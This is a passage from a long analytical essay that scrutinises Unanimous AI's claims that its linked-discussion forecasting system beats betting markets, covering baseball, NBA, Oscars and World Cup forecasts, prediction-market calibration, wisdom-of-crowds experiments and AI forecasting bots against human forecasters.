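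The baseball rooms without Scout offer a rough comparison, because they contained only people and no agent carried arguments between them. They picked winners with 60.0% accuracy when the odds implied 55.1%. A year earlier, Schumann and colleagues had groups of 20 to 25 fans, linked by surrogate agents, pick the winners of 59 baseball games. Those groups got 34 right, or 57.6%, when the odds implied about 55%. So separate rooms of four or five people did at least as well against the odds as linked groups about five times their size. The games and the fans were different, and luck could easily move either figure by six or seven percentage points, so this doesn't show that the links are useless. But the company has published nothing closer to a test of the links on real games.

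## Has the method done as well in other forecasts?

Schumann and colleagues, the four researchers who ran the NBA study, had already tested baseball forecasts with much the same set-up. The main difference was that the groups were asked who would win and by how many runs. In the summer of 2025, groups of 20 to 25 fans used Thinkscape to forecast four Major League Baseball games in each of 15 sessions. Rain cancelled one game, which left 59. Because the groups were picking winners, the benchmark for their accuracy is the chance of winning that bookmakers' odds gave the teams they picked, rather than 50%.

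### Baseball in 2025

The software turned each discussion into a forecast margin. Schumann and colleagues labelled a forecast "high confidence" if the margin was at least 1.5 runs, the usual spread in baseball betting, and "low confidence" if it was smaller.

| Forecasts | Games | Right–wrong | Accuracy | Implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 27 | 21–6 | 78% | 57% |
| Low confidence | 32 | 13–19 | 41% | 53% |
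| All | 59 | 34–25 | 58% | 55% |

The abstract leads with the 78%, which has a p-value of 0.020 against the odds. The groups got between five and six more of the high-confidence games right than the odds implied, but four fewer of the low-confidence games. Over all 59 games, they beat the odds by less than two games. A forecaster no better than the odds would do at least that well nearly 40% of the time.

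The groups backed the bookmakers' favourite in 43 games, 23 with high confidence and 20 with low confidence. According to the authors, 78% of the high-confidence picks and 41% of the low-confidence picks were correct. The second figure must be wrong, because 8 out of 20 is 40% and 9 out of 20 is 45%. If 8 of the low-confidence picks were correct, backing the favourite in every game would have given 34 correct picks, the same as the groups. If 9 were correct, it would have given 36.

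The contrast between the two confidence levels is more impressive. If the 34 correct picks had been distributed at random among the 59 games, the high-confidence set would have included 21 or more of them only 0.4% of the time. Easier games explain little of the contrast, because the odds for the two sets differed by only four percentage points. The 1.5-run cutoff has an obvious justification, though the authors don't say when they chose it.

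The low-confidence picks went 13–19, which is worse than coin flips. A group with nothing to add to the odds should still have been right about 53% of the time. The authors suggest that fans who couldn't find good arguments fell back on a habit of backing favourites. That habit can lose a bettor money if favourites are overpriced, but it shouldn't push accuracy far below what the odds imply, because a favourite's chance of winning doesn't depend on why somebody picked it. Bad luck is a simpler explanation, and if luck was that uneven, good luck may have improved the 21–6 record too.

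The betting returns follow the same pattern. A $100 bet on each high-confidence pick would have made $997, a return of 37%. Betting against every low-confidence pick would have made $736, according to the paper. A bettor who followed all 59 picks would have made roughly $250 on $5,900, or about 4%, with payouts estimated from the average odds.

In baseball, the high-confidence picks won by enough to cover the 1.5-run spread 63% of the time. That isn't comparable to the NBA groups' 62%, because baseball bookmakers typically leave the spread at 1.5 runs and adjust the payout. Schumann and colleagues report a profit of $1,245 on the baseball bets, which implies an average win of about $132 per $100 staked, so a bettor would have broken even by winning about 43% of them.

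### Did the NBA study repeat the baseball result?

Both studies asked whether livelier discussions produced better picks, but they measured and divided the discussions differently. In the baseball study, the authors counted messages per minute and split the games at the average:

| Forecasts | Livelier than average | Quieter than average |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 14–2 (88%) | 7–4 (64%) |
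| Low confidence | 4–9 (31%) | 9–10 (47%) |
| All | 18–11 (62%) | 16–14 (53%) |

The abstract also features the 88%, the best of the four combinations. Among the low-confidence forecasts, the livelier discussions produced worse picks. The authors argue that a group that debates hard and still can't decide must have found the arguments evenly balanced, but that would lead to a record near 50%, and the actual record was 31%. Across all the games, the livelier discussions did better by nine percentage points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

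For the NBA study, the authors switched to measuring characters per minute per participant and separated the lowest quarter from the rest. They also led with the results for all the picks instead of the confident ones, and they added the toss-up rule, which the baseball study didn't have. These changes mean that few of the two studies' results can be compared directly.

| Result | Baseball, 2025 | NBA, 2026 |
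|---|---|---|
| All picks | 34–25 | 31–19 |
| High-confidence picks | 21–6 | not reported |
| Low-confidence picks | 13–19 | not reported |
| Livelier than average | 18–11 | not reported |
| Quieter than average | 16–14 | not reported |
| All but the quietest quarter | not reported | 26–12 |
| Quietest quarter | not reported | 5–7 |

Changing the analysis between studies, like trying several filters within one, gives researchers more chances to find a positive result by luck. If they can use all picks or only the confident ones, and split at the average or at the lowest quarter, they have four possible headline results. If a method had no skill and the four results were unrelated, at least one would fall below the 5% threshold by luck 19% of the time. The four would actually share many of the same games, so the figure would be lower, but still above 5%. A second study that repeats the first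 one's analysis unchanged has only one chance to succeed by luck, which makes a successful repeat convincing.

The NBA games were a good opportunity for such a repeat. If the baseball results held, confident picks from lively discussions should do best, and hesitant picks from lively discussions should do worst. Rosenberg and colleagues had the data to test this but didn't, and they cite the baseball study in support of their method without mentioning its results.

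Livelier discussion went with better picks in baseball's high-confidence forecasts, as it did in the NBA study. Neither pattern is strong by itself. If conversation rate made no difference to the 27 confident baseball picks, the livelier discussions would still do at least this much better by chance about 16% of the time.

Both studies report the results for all picks, so the records can be combined. The groups got 65 of 109 games right, when about 57 would be expected from the baseball odds and from even chances in the NBA. The one-sided p-value is about 0.08, compared with 0.059 for the NBA study alone, so adding the baseball games slightly weakens the evidence that the groups can beat the bookmakers.

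### The Oscars

Unanimous AI also publishes forecasts of major events. Readers can see these forecasts before anyone knows the result, which avoids one weakness of the studies.

For the 2025 Academy Awards, Unanimous AI (2025) counted 14 correct picks out of 16 and reported that this beat the experts at the *New York Times* and *Variety*. WHYY's *The 2025 Oscars* (2025) described a ceremony with "only one real surprise", at which most awards went to people who had already been winning that season. A film fan who picked the favourites would also have scored well, so the result is weak evidence that the method can do more than identify favourites.

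The company's 2026 Oscars forecast was a better test because it included probabilities and went against the favourite in one category. On 13 March, two days before the ceremony, 35 film fans discussed four awards by video for 20 minutes. Unanimous AI's *Predicting the Oscars Using 35 Movie Fans Connected by AI Agents* (2026) called the group's Best Picture choice, *Sinners*, a "contrarian pick". The table compares the group's probabilities with prices on the prediction market Kalshi on the afternoon of the ceremony. The prices are from DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Oscars Odds* (2026), and the winners are from KQED's *‘One Battle After Another’ Takes Best Picture* (2026).

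| Award | Group's pick | Group | Kalshi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actress | Jessie Buckley | 70% | 96% | Right |
| Best Actor | Michael B. Jordan | 76% | 61% | Right |
| Best Director | Paul Thomas Anderson | 59% | 93% | Right |
| Best Picture | *Sinners* | 47% | 23% at most | Wrong |

Kalshi gave *One Battle After Another*, which won, a 77% chance and *Sinners* the remaining 23%. The market favourites took all four awards, so the group was wrong about the only one where it disagreed with the market. Professional critics had also expected *Sinners* to lose. Michigan Public's *Why 'Sinners' should win best picture (but probably won't)* (2026) appeared on the day the company published its forecast.

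Unlike the NBA picks, the group's four picks came with probabilities, so they can be scored. The group's average Brier score was 0.134, and Kalshi's on the same four outcomes was 0.053 or lower (lower is better). Kalshi's traders had two more days, but that accounts for only part of the difference. Jordan's price moved most, and The Prediction Report (2026) put it at about 50% on Kalshi around 11 March. With that price in place of 61%, Kalshi's score would still be below 0.08.

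The group deserves credit for Jordan, whom it gave a much higher chance than the market did, but it was too cautious about Buckley and Anderson, who were both near-certain to win. Four awards are far too few to rank two forecasters, and a pick with a 47% chance is more likely to fail than not. Still, the market did better in one of the few cases where the company's probabilities can be compared with a market's.

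### The World Cup

The company's most successful forecast, made in June 2026, was for the football World Cup. For 40 minutes, 44 fans and 11 AI agents debated who would win. Unlike the agents in the NBA study, these argued for their own views as well as passing on other people's. (The company's August announcement gave the numbers as 80 people and 20 agents, perhaps because 44 and 11 are 80% and 20% of the total.) In its press release of 12 June, Unanimous AI named Spain as the likely winner, followed by France, Argentina and England, with Norway as the best outsider.

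These forecasts all turned out well. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final, as DW's *Spain wins second World Cup after beating Argentina in final* (2026) reported. England beat France 6–4 in the match for third place, according to DeFi Rate's *$789.7M Traded on 2026 World Cup Winner Markets as Spain Wins* (2026), so the group's top four picks were the four semi-finalists. Norway reached its first World Cup quarter-final and lost to England only after extra time.

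Spain was also the market favourite. On 11 June Polymarket gave it a 17% chance, ahead of France, England, Portugal and Argentina, in that order (NDTV Profit, *FIFA World Cup 2026 Prediction*, 2026). The group's top four included Argentina instead of Portugal, and the group was right. But Argentina was not an obscure choice, since it was the defending champion and ranked first in the official world rankings, with Spain second and France third. Norway was ninth on Polymarket's list, so reaching the last eight would roughly match expectations.

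Other forecasters reached similar answers without a debate. Hindustan Times' *An AI model has picked the 2026 World Cup winner* described a model that one person built with an AI system in a few hours. The model simulated the tournament 10,000 times, and the four most frequent winners were Spain, Argentina, France and England. A group of European statisticians also made Spain the favourite. *Here's who'll win the World Cup, according to science* (Noone, 2026) noted that they had correctly picked the women's champion in 2019 but were wrong about the men's in 2022 and the women's in 2023.

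The company argued that its group had recognised Spain's strength better than traders had, since traders rated Spain and France almost equally. On 10 June, Kalshi (2026) gave Spain a 16.5% chance of winning and France 16.3%. The group expressed its preference as a "Scaled Ranking", on which France scored 2.22 and Argentina 6.08. The company didn't convert these scores into chances of winning, so nobody can check how much more confident the group was than traders were.

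The company also changed its description of the task. In its June release, it said the group had debated which team was most likely to win. In a later account, Unanimous AI (2026) listed predicting "the final four teams" as one of three aims. The four teams most likely to win can differ from the four most likely to reach the semi-finals, because the draw can put two strong teams on course to meet earlier.

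### How much a single success is worth

Suppose the group had given Spain a 34% chance, twice Polymarket's figure. Spain's win would then have been twice as likely under the group's forecast as under the market's. Someone who had considered the two equally credible should now favour the group by two to one, which still leaves the question far from settled. If the group's figure was the same as the market's, Spain's win would not be evidence that either forecasts better.

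The number of attempts matters too. A forecaster who names a winner with a 17% chance in each of ten unrelated tournaments has an 84% chance of getting at least one right. Unanimous AI has filed 279 blog posts under sports predictions, almost all of them older than Thinkscape. Some of the newer predictions were right, including that the Los Angeles Dodgers would win the 2024 World Series and that the Philadelphia Eagles would win the 2025 Super Bowl. A handful of successes from a company that forecasts so often can't be judged without a list of all its forecasts.

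A group of 40 fans made six forecasts about the 2026 Super Bowl, including that the Seattle Seahawks would beat a spread of 4.5 points. Unanimous AI (2026) was "proud to report" that four were correct, but this is an ordinary result. If each forecast was an even bet, someone flipping coins would get four or more right about a third of the time.

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Thinkscape's forecasting accuracy, which would carry more weight than the company's own. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that even the November 2026 experiment with co-agents ran on the company's platform. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) comes closest to an independent test, but it covers a different system with no human forecasters. In one of its four studies, groups of AI models discussed upcoming sports events, and the researchers recorded Polymarket's prices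 at the same time. After discussion, the models forecast better than a crowd of models answering independently and about as well as the market. Neither the baseball study nor the NBA study has such a comparison.

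## Why might a discussion beat a market, or fail to?

In its June press release, Unanimous AI attributed its NBA result to the timing of people's contributions. It argued that traders in a prediction market act one after another and each forecast influences the next, so prices gather momentum and swing too far in one direction, then the other, before they settle. In a linked discussion, the company said, everyone contributes at the same time, so the best arguments surface quickly and make the forecast more accurate.

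The contrast between discussions and markets is weaker than it sounds. People in a Thinkscape room read earlier messages before they write their own, and a live graph shows them which way others are leaning, so early comments influence later ones there too. Swings in a market price matter only if they are still going on when someone uses the price as a forecast. In its blog post about the study, Unanimous AI accepted that a market eventually converges, given enough time and people.

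Economists usually expect momentum to limit itself, because traders can profit by betting against a price that has moved too far. If excited traders push Minnesota shares to 56 cents when the team has only a 50% chance of beating the spread, anyone who notices can buy Portland shares at about 44 cents, which pushes the price back. One well-informed person with $5,000 can also outweigh a hundred fans with $10 each.

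The same reasoning leads to an old objection to the company's claims. In 2016, 20 people using its earlier Swarm method picked the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby, and the company made $10,822 from a $20 bet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Smarter as a group* quoted a sceptical computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, who thought a method as good as advertised would easily make money on prediction markets.

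The strength of this argument depends on the size of the advantage. At a bookmaker's usual odds, betting $1,000 on each of the 50 NBA picks would have earned about $9,200, several times what the participants cost. If the groups' true accuracy were 55%, the same bets would earn about $2,500 on average, and paying the participants would use up nearly all of it. A small advantage could therefore be real but not worth betting on, while it would be harder to explain why nobody was using a large one.

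### Do basketball prices overshoot?

Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, tested how prices respond to news during NBA games. They matched minute-by-minute prices from Kalshi's moneyline markets with a record of every play in 1,438 games. They used the score, the time left and the pre-game price to estimate each team's chance of winning at every moment. If traders overreacted to news, prices would move more than these estimates did.

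When a team's estimated chance rose by ten percentage points, its market price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute, then kept drifting upwards for several minutes. The drift came from traders catching up with the score, though on a chart it would look like momentum. The initial rise fell further short when there was little trading. Nobody could easily profit from the drift, because trading costs were larger than the gain.

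The fans in the NBA study made their forecasts before the games, so the movement of prices on the last day matters more. Angelini and De Angelis compared each team's price 24 hours before the start with its final pre-game price. If traders had overshot, a ten-point rise in price would have meant a rise of less than ten points in the team's actual chance of winning. The researchers estimated a rise of about 13 points, with a margin of error that included ten, so they found no sign of overshooting.

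Polymarket's prices in the NBA study are also hard to reconcile with the company's explanation. Shares in the groups' picks cost between 49 and 51 cents, so momentum had not moved prices far from 50 cents. If those picks really had a 62% chance of winning, the prices were too close to 50 cents, and traders had underreacted to what the fans knew rather than overshot.

### What a well-calibrated price can and can't show

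A market is calibrated if its prices match how often the events being traded on happen. To check this, a researcher can collect all the shares that traded at about 70 cents and count how many paid out. In a well-calibrated market, about 70% would. If 83% did, traders had been too cautious.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, ran this kind of check on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket. Le described the relationship between a price p and the actual frequency P with the formula

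log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = a + b × log[p ÷ (1 − p)].

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. For political contracts on Kalshi two to seven days before they closed, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents meant a chance of about 83% (taking a as zero). For sports contracts in the last 48 hours, b was between 0.90 and 1.10, so the same price meant a chance between 68% and 72%.

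Polymarket's NBA prices are also fairly accurate. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied its markets on game winners in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*. In the 2026 season, the average Brier score improved from 0.205 a day before the game to 0.200 an hour before, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The final pre-game prices on Kalshi scored 0.199 in Angelini and De Angelis's sample.

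Jia and colleagues then looked for information that prices did not reflect. They trained a model to adjust the market's probabilities six hours before each game, using recent price moves, trading volume and the behaviour of individual accounts. Their strategy made money on the late-2025 games they used to choose it, though the profit could have been luck. It lost money when they applied it unchanged to games in 2026. A 31–19 record could likewise fail to hold up in later games.

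All this is weaker evidence about point spreads than it may seem. In Le's formula, a price of 50 cents makes the last term zero, so b has no effect. A market that gave every team a price of 50 cents to beat the spread would be well calibrated if half of them did, but nobody could tell from its prices which teams would. So even if a market is well calibrated near 50 cents, somebody else could still know more.

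*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026), a study of trading on Kalshi before the 2024 American elections, gives a better idea of where to look for mistakes. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30, so they hardly resembled the electorate. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of the areas where they lived.

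In the national race, the average Brier scores of Kalshi and three other betting-based forecasts were between 0.166 and 0.185, while three models based on opinion polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. This fits the standard account, in which active traders with money at stake correct everyone else. But the evidence is limited because the presidential race had a single outcome. The markets had given Donald Trump a higher chance than the models did, so his victory improved all the markets' scores.

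The markets did worse where there was little money. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. A poll-based model scored 0.192 on those races and Kalshi scored 0.241, where lower is better. A group of fans would probably have its best chance against a thinly traded market, and markets on NBA spreads are much more thinly traded than those on winners.

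### When talking improves a crowd's answer

Some of the best support for the company comes from independent research on discussion. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants first worked alone, with 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone could revise their own answers.

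When the researchers averaged the answers of four of the 280 groups with complete data, the error was 49.2% smaller than when they averaged the first answers of all 1,400 individuals. Answering a second time explains little of the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on questions the groups hadn't discussed. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, including following the most confident person. In a follow-up with 100 students, most said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

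However, these groups never heard from one another, and that seems to have mattered. The answer from one group, or the combined answer from two, was no better than the average of their members' first guesses. The results improved on that average only when the researchers combined three or more groups. Discussion had brought estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups' estimates further apart, so one group's mistake could offset another's.

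Thinkscape's agents carry arguments between rooms throughout the discussion. This could spread a good point that was raised in only one room, or it could lead people in every room to make the same mistake. The Buenos Aires experiment supports dividing people into small rooms but provides no evidence for linking the rooms.

The type of question also matters. If one group guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 250 metres tall and another guesses 400, the average is close to the truth. A point spread allows only two picks, so if most rooms choose the wrong team, combining their picks gives the wrong answer.

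Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for being close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates on some questions and nothing on others, but they could never talk to each other.

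Seeing other people's numbers made the estimates more alike without making the group significantly more accurate. The students nevertheless became more confident. A mathematical identity shows how agreement can grow while accuracy stays the same. Measured in squared errors,

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 95 and 115.

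| | Guesses | Average individual error | Diversity | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 and 130 | 650 | 625 | 25 |
| After | 95 and 115 | 125 | 100 | 25 |

Both people are now closer to the truth and to each other, but their average is still 105. Agreement at the end of a Thinkscape session is therefore weak evidence that the group is right, and so is confidence, even though the software gives extra weight to people who sound sure.

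Unlike the Zurich students, Thinkscape users hear reasons along with other people's positions. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), Gürçay, Mellers and Baron were surprised by the Zurich result because earlier research had found that feedback, whether statistics or arguments, improved accuracy. Navajas and colleagues cite this work as evidence that discussion in an online chat room improves estimates.

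Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, offered a way to reconcile these findings. They had people make estimates, then revise them after seeing the answers of others in a network. A control group revised without seeing any answers. If everyone in a network has the same number of connections, influence can make the group's average more accurate. This happens when people who start close to the truth revise less than the others, which moves the average towards them. If a few people have far more influence than the rest, the result depends on whether those few are right. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, added a second experiment on financial forecasts and concluded that influence can improve individuals' accuracy too.

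In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of a network depends on the estimates people hold at the start as well as the network's shape.

Thinkscape's matching engine favors challenging arguments, so a few dissenters can gain the outsized influence that Becker and colleagues warn about, even though Thinkscape resembles a network of equals in assigning people at random to rooms of about the same size. The forecast then gets better or worse depending on whether those dissenters are right.

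### Forecasting teams against markets

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) directly compared markets with groups of forecasters. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of a tournament on world politics. The researchers randomly assigned them either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll", where some worked alone and others in teams. The organisers ranked traders by their earnings and poll participants by their Brier scores. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that in theory the markets should "always win".

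Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The teams beat the market only after the researchers gave less weight to older forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for underconfidence or overconfidence.

This is good evidence that groups of people who share information can beat a market, and random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose to join the teams. It doesn't apply easily to the NBA study, because the tournament's researchers weighted people by their past accuracy, whereas Thinkscape weighted them by how convinced they sounded. Unanimous AI could have tried weighting by accuracy, since 43 of its fans had forecast at least 12 games, though records that short would have been a poor guide to skill.

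Choosing better forecasters might help more than weighting random ones. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a follow-up using three seasons of tournament data, found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying elite forecasters. So people who earn a lot in a market should also do well in a poll of top performers.

Timing also helped the tournament teams. Their biggest advantage over the market came early in long-running questions, before traders had much chance to act. By contrast, fans who forecast a game on the day it is played face a spread that bookmakers and bettors have already had time to correct.

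A discussion can be useful alongside a market. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) combined market prices with the probabilities that people stated when asked. The combination was significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the prices didn't reflect everything people knew. If Thinkscape's forecasts came as probabilities, someone could test whether combining them with Polymarket's prices also improves accuracy.

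### What could fans add to a point spread?

An argument about a spread can be true and persuasive but still useless if the bookmaker has already allowed for it. Suppose Minnesota played the night before, and DraftKings lowered the spread from 7 points to 5.5 because its players would be tired. If a fan points out that they will be tired, the agents carry this point to every room, and people switch to Portland because of it, those people are counting the same fact twice.

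To improve the pick, a fan has to raise a factor that the spread leaves out, or show that bookmakers have misjudged how much a factor matters. That requires some idea of what the spread would have been without that factor, which few fans are likely to have. This is a serious problem for the idea that the best argument wins, because the argument that most changes people's view of the game may not improve their pick.

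Fans could still know things that matter. Someone who watches every Portland game might notice that a player returning from injury is moving badly before it shows up in the statistics. A fan might also see news just before the bookmakers react, though that advantage would probably last only minutes. Whatever the fans knew, it helped them little when they forecast alone, since they averaged 52%.

A discussion could do much better than its members would alone if each of them knew something the others didn't. Suppose three fans all favour Minnesota, but each knows one small point in Portland's favour that the others don't. They would vote three to nothing for Minnesota, but if they talked, they might see that the three points together outweigh their reasons for backing Minnesota. This is probably the most plausible way for a five-minute chat to turn fans who are barely better than chance into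 a group that beats the spread. It would work only if the bookmakers had missed the same points and the fans could find them in the 30 to 45 words that each person typed per game.

### The case for using it at work

Discussion should help more inside an organisation, where useful facts are often scattered among employees and no bookmaker has collected them. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a product will be ready by March. A buyer knows that a part is late, and an engineer knows that last week's test failed. Neither fact is public, and most of their colleagues haven't heard either. Once someone mentions these facts, others can check them and revise their forecasts accordingly.

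Rosenberg drew a similar distinction in 2025. He wrote that methods for aggregating individual answers are useful for narrow tasks such as forecasting but work poorly on the complex, open-ended problems of real organisations. By that reasoning, Thinkscape should have a relatively small advantage in predicting NBA games.

Unanimous AI, which sells Thinkscape, argues that prediction markets never caught on in workplaces because they need too many people, take too long and give no reasons for their forecasts. The company says Thinkscape lets 12 to 250 people make a forecast in a short meeting and then lists the arguments on each side that influenced them most.

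Healy et al. (2010) provide independent evidence that small markets are a problem. In laboratory experiments designed to resemble companies' internal markets, they found that an iterated poll did better than a market when information was complex and there were few traders. In an iterated poll, people answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again. Such a poll needs no AI agents and costs very little, so a company considering Thinkscape should compare it with an iterated poll as well as with a market.

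The claim about speed is reasonable for a decision that has to be made today. A market has the advantage over a longer period because its price can change whenever news arrives, but a team has to meet again to update its forecast.

The reasons people give may be the most useful part of a discussion. A manager can't tell what to fix from a market price of 40 cents on a project finishing by March, but might learn which part is late from a list of arguments. The arguments that persuaded people won't always be correct, but in a workplace the manager can often check them before acting.

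Employees may be less frank than the fans were. Rosenberg and colleagues used text chat to keep the paid participants anonymous, and the fans had nothing to lose by disagreeing with strangers. In a meeting, people may hesitate to contradict their boss. Lorenz and colleagues noted that their experiment left out authority and group pressure, which can add to social influence in real life. An anonymous market rewards an employee who correctly bets against the boss. Thinkscape can keep the boss in one small room, but if an agent repeats the boss's argument in other rooms and people recognise it, they may be just as reluctant to object.

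## Would AI forecasters do better without the people?

Unanimous AI promotes Hyperchat AI as a way to make groups of people smarter instead of replacing them with AI. That argument depends on the people adding something, which the NBA study didn't test. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't have an AI model forecast the same 50 games alone, so nobody knows how many it would have got right.

AI can play at least three roles in a group forecast. It can relay people's arguments to one another, as the surrogate agents did for Rosenberg and colleagues. It can inform people, as the co-agents did in half of the baseball rooms in Schumann and colleagues' study. It can also make forecasts itself, alone or alongside people. The agents in the company's World Cup forecast both relayed arguments and argued for their own views. An AI that is good at one of these roles may be no use in another. Most of the progress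 in 2026 was in AI that makes forecasts itself.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as a team of its best human forecasters. In the summer 2026 tournament, ten of these professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December.

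The platform's head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the professionals gave the correct answer a 50% chance and the bots gave it 40%, the bots score −22 on that question. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the professionals had assigned it 50%.

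| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The bots made no clear progress for four seasons, then almost caught up with the professionals in less than a year. In the spring, Metaculus compared the two teams on 99 shared questions, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to a possible OpenAI share listing, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through lucky answers to the shared ones.

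The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence that the professionals were better. The margin of error, calculated from the p-value, is about six points in either direction, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

These bots are more elaborate than an ordinary chatbot because their developers typically add news searches and combine several models. When Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, it was tracking mainstream models that all used one standard prompt. By November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), ordinary models were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

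### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, and half from "dataset" questions, which software generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, converted to a scale on which 50% is equivalent to always answering 50–50 and 100% is perfect.

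In the spring, superforecasters still led on both kinds of question, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The best system, from Cassi AI, was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.41). On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median.

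The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the questions AI systems answer now. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem, because both teams answer the same questions at the same time.

Another objection, from Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026), is that a system can do well on market questions by copying the market. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection still matters here because a system that copies prices can't beat the market, only match it. On a point spread, the price it copies would be about 50 cents.

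### Winning a cup and making money

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that in July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The winning AI's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The human entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and luck matters a lot in a single season of about fifty questions.

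AI forecasters have also made real money, which is the test that Roman Yampolskiy proposed for Unanimous AI's method in 2016. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. The company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. Luck alone is a poor explanation for a profit as large as the Preseen developer's, although people hear more about winners than losers.

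The developer behind it told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the result because his AI had already made most of the easy profits. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for the few that are mispriced. The groups in the NBA study had to discuss whichever four games they were given, and the prices for those games may not have had any significant errors.

Cost is another difference. FutureSearch's system read more than 200 sources and answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. A five-minute NBA forecast by 27 people cost about $44 in participant payments. A team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

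Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explained that he had changed his mind because he had come to think that people often use judgment as a substitute for research they don't have time to do, and that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He still found that AI forecasters were sometimes overconfident and missed connections that other forecasters would make.

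### Does adding people help?

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI and human forecasts for 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers collected every forecast while the fundraising was under way, so nobody could look up the results. Each AI model read summaries of two projects at a time and picked the one that would raise more money. It judged every pair in both orders, which made 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the projects by how often the model had picked them.

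They also recruited 346 managers through Prolific, the company that supplied the fans for the NBA study. Each manager made three of the same comparisons, and the researchers pooled the answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects without any technology.

The table shows how closely each ranking matched the money raised. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, and random rankings average zero.

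| Forecaster | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, combined | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 |

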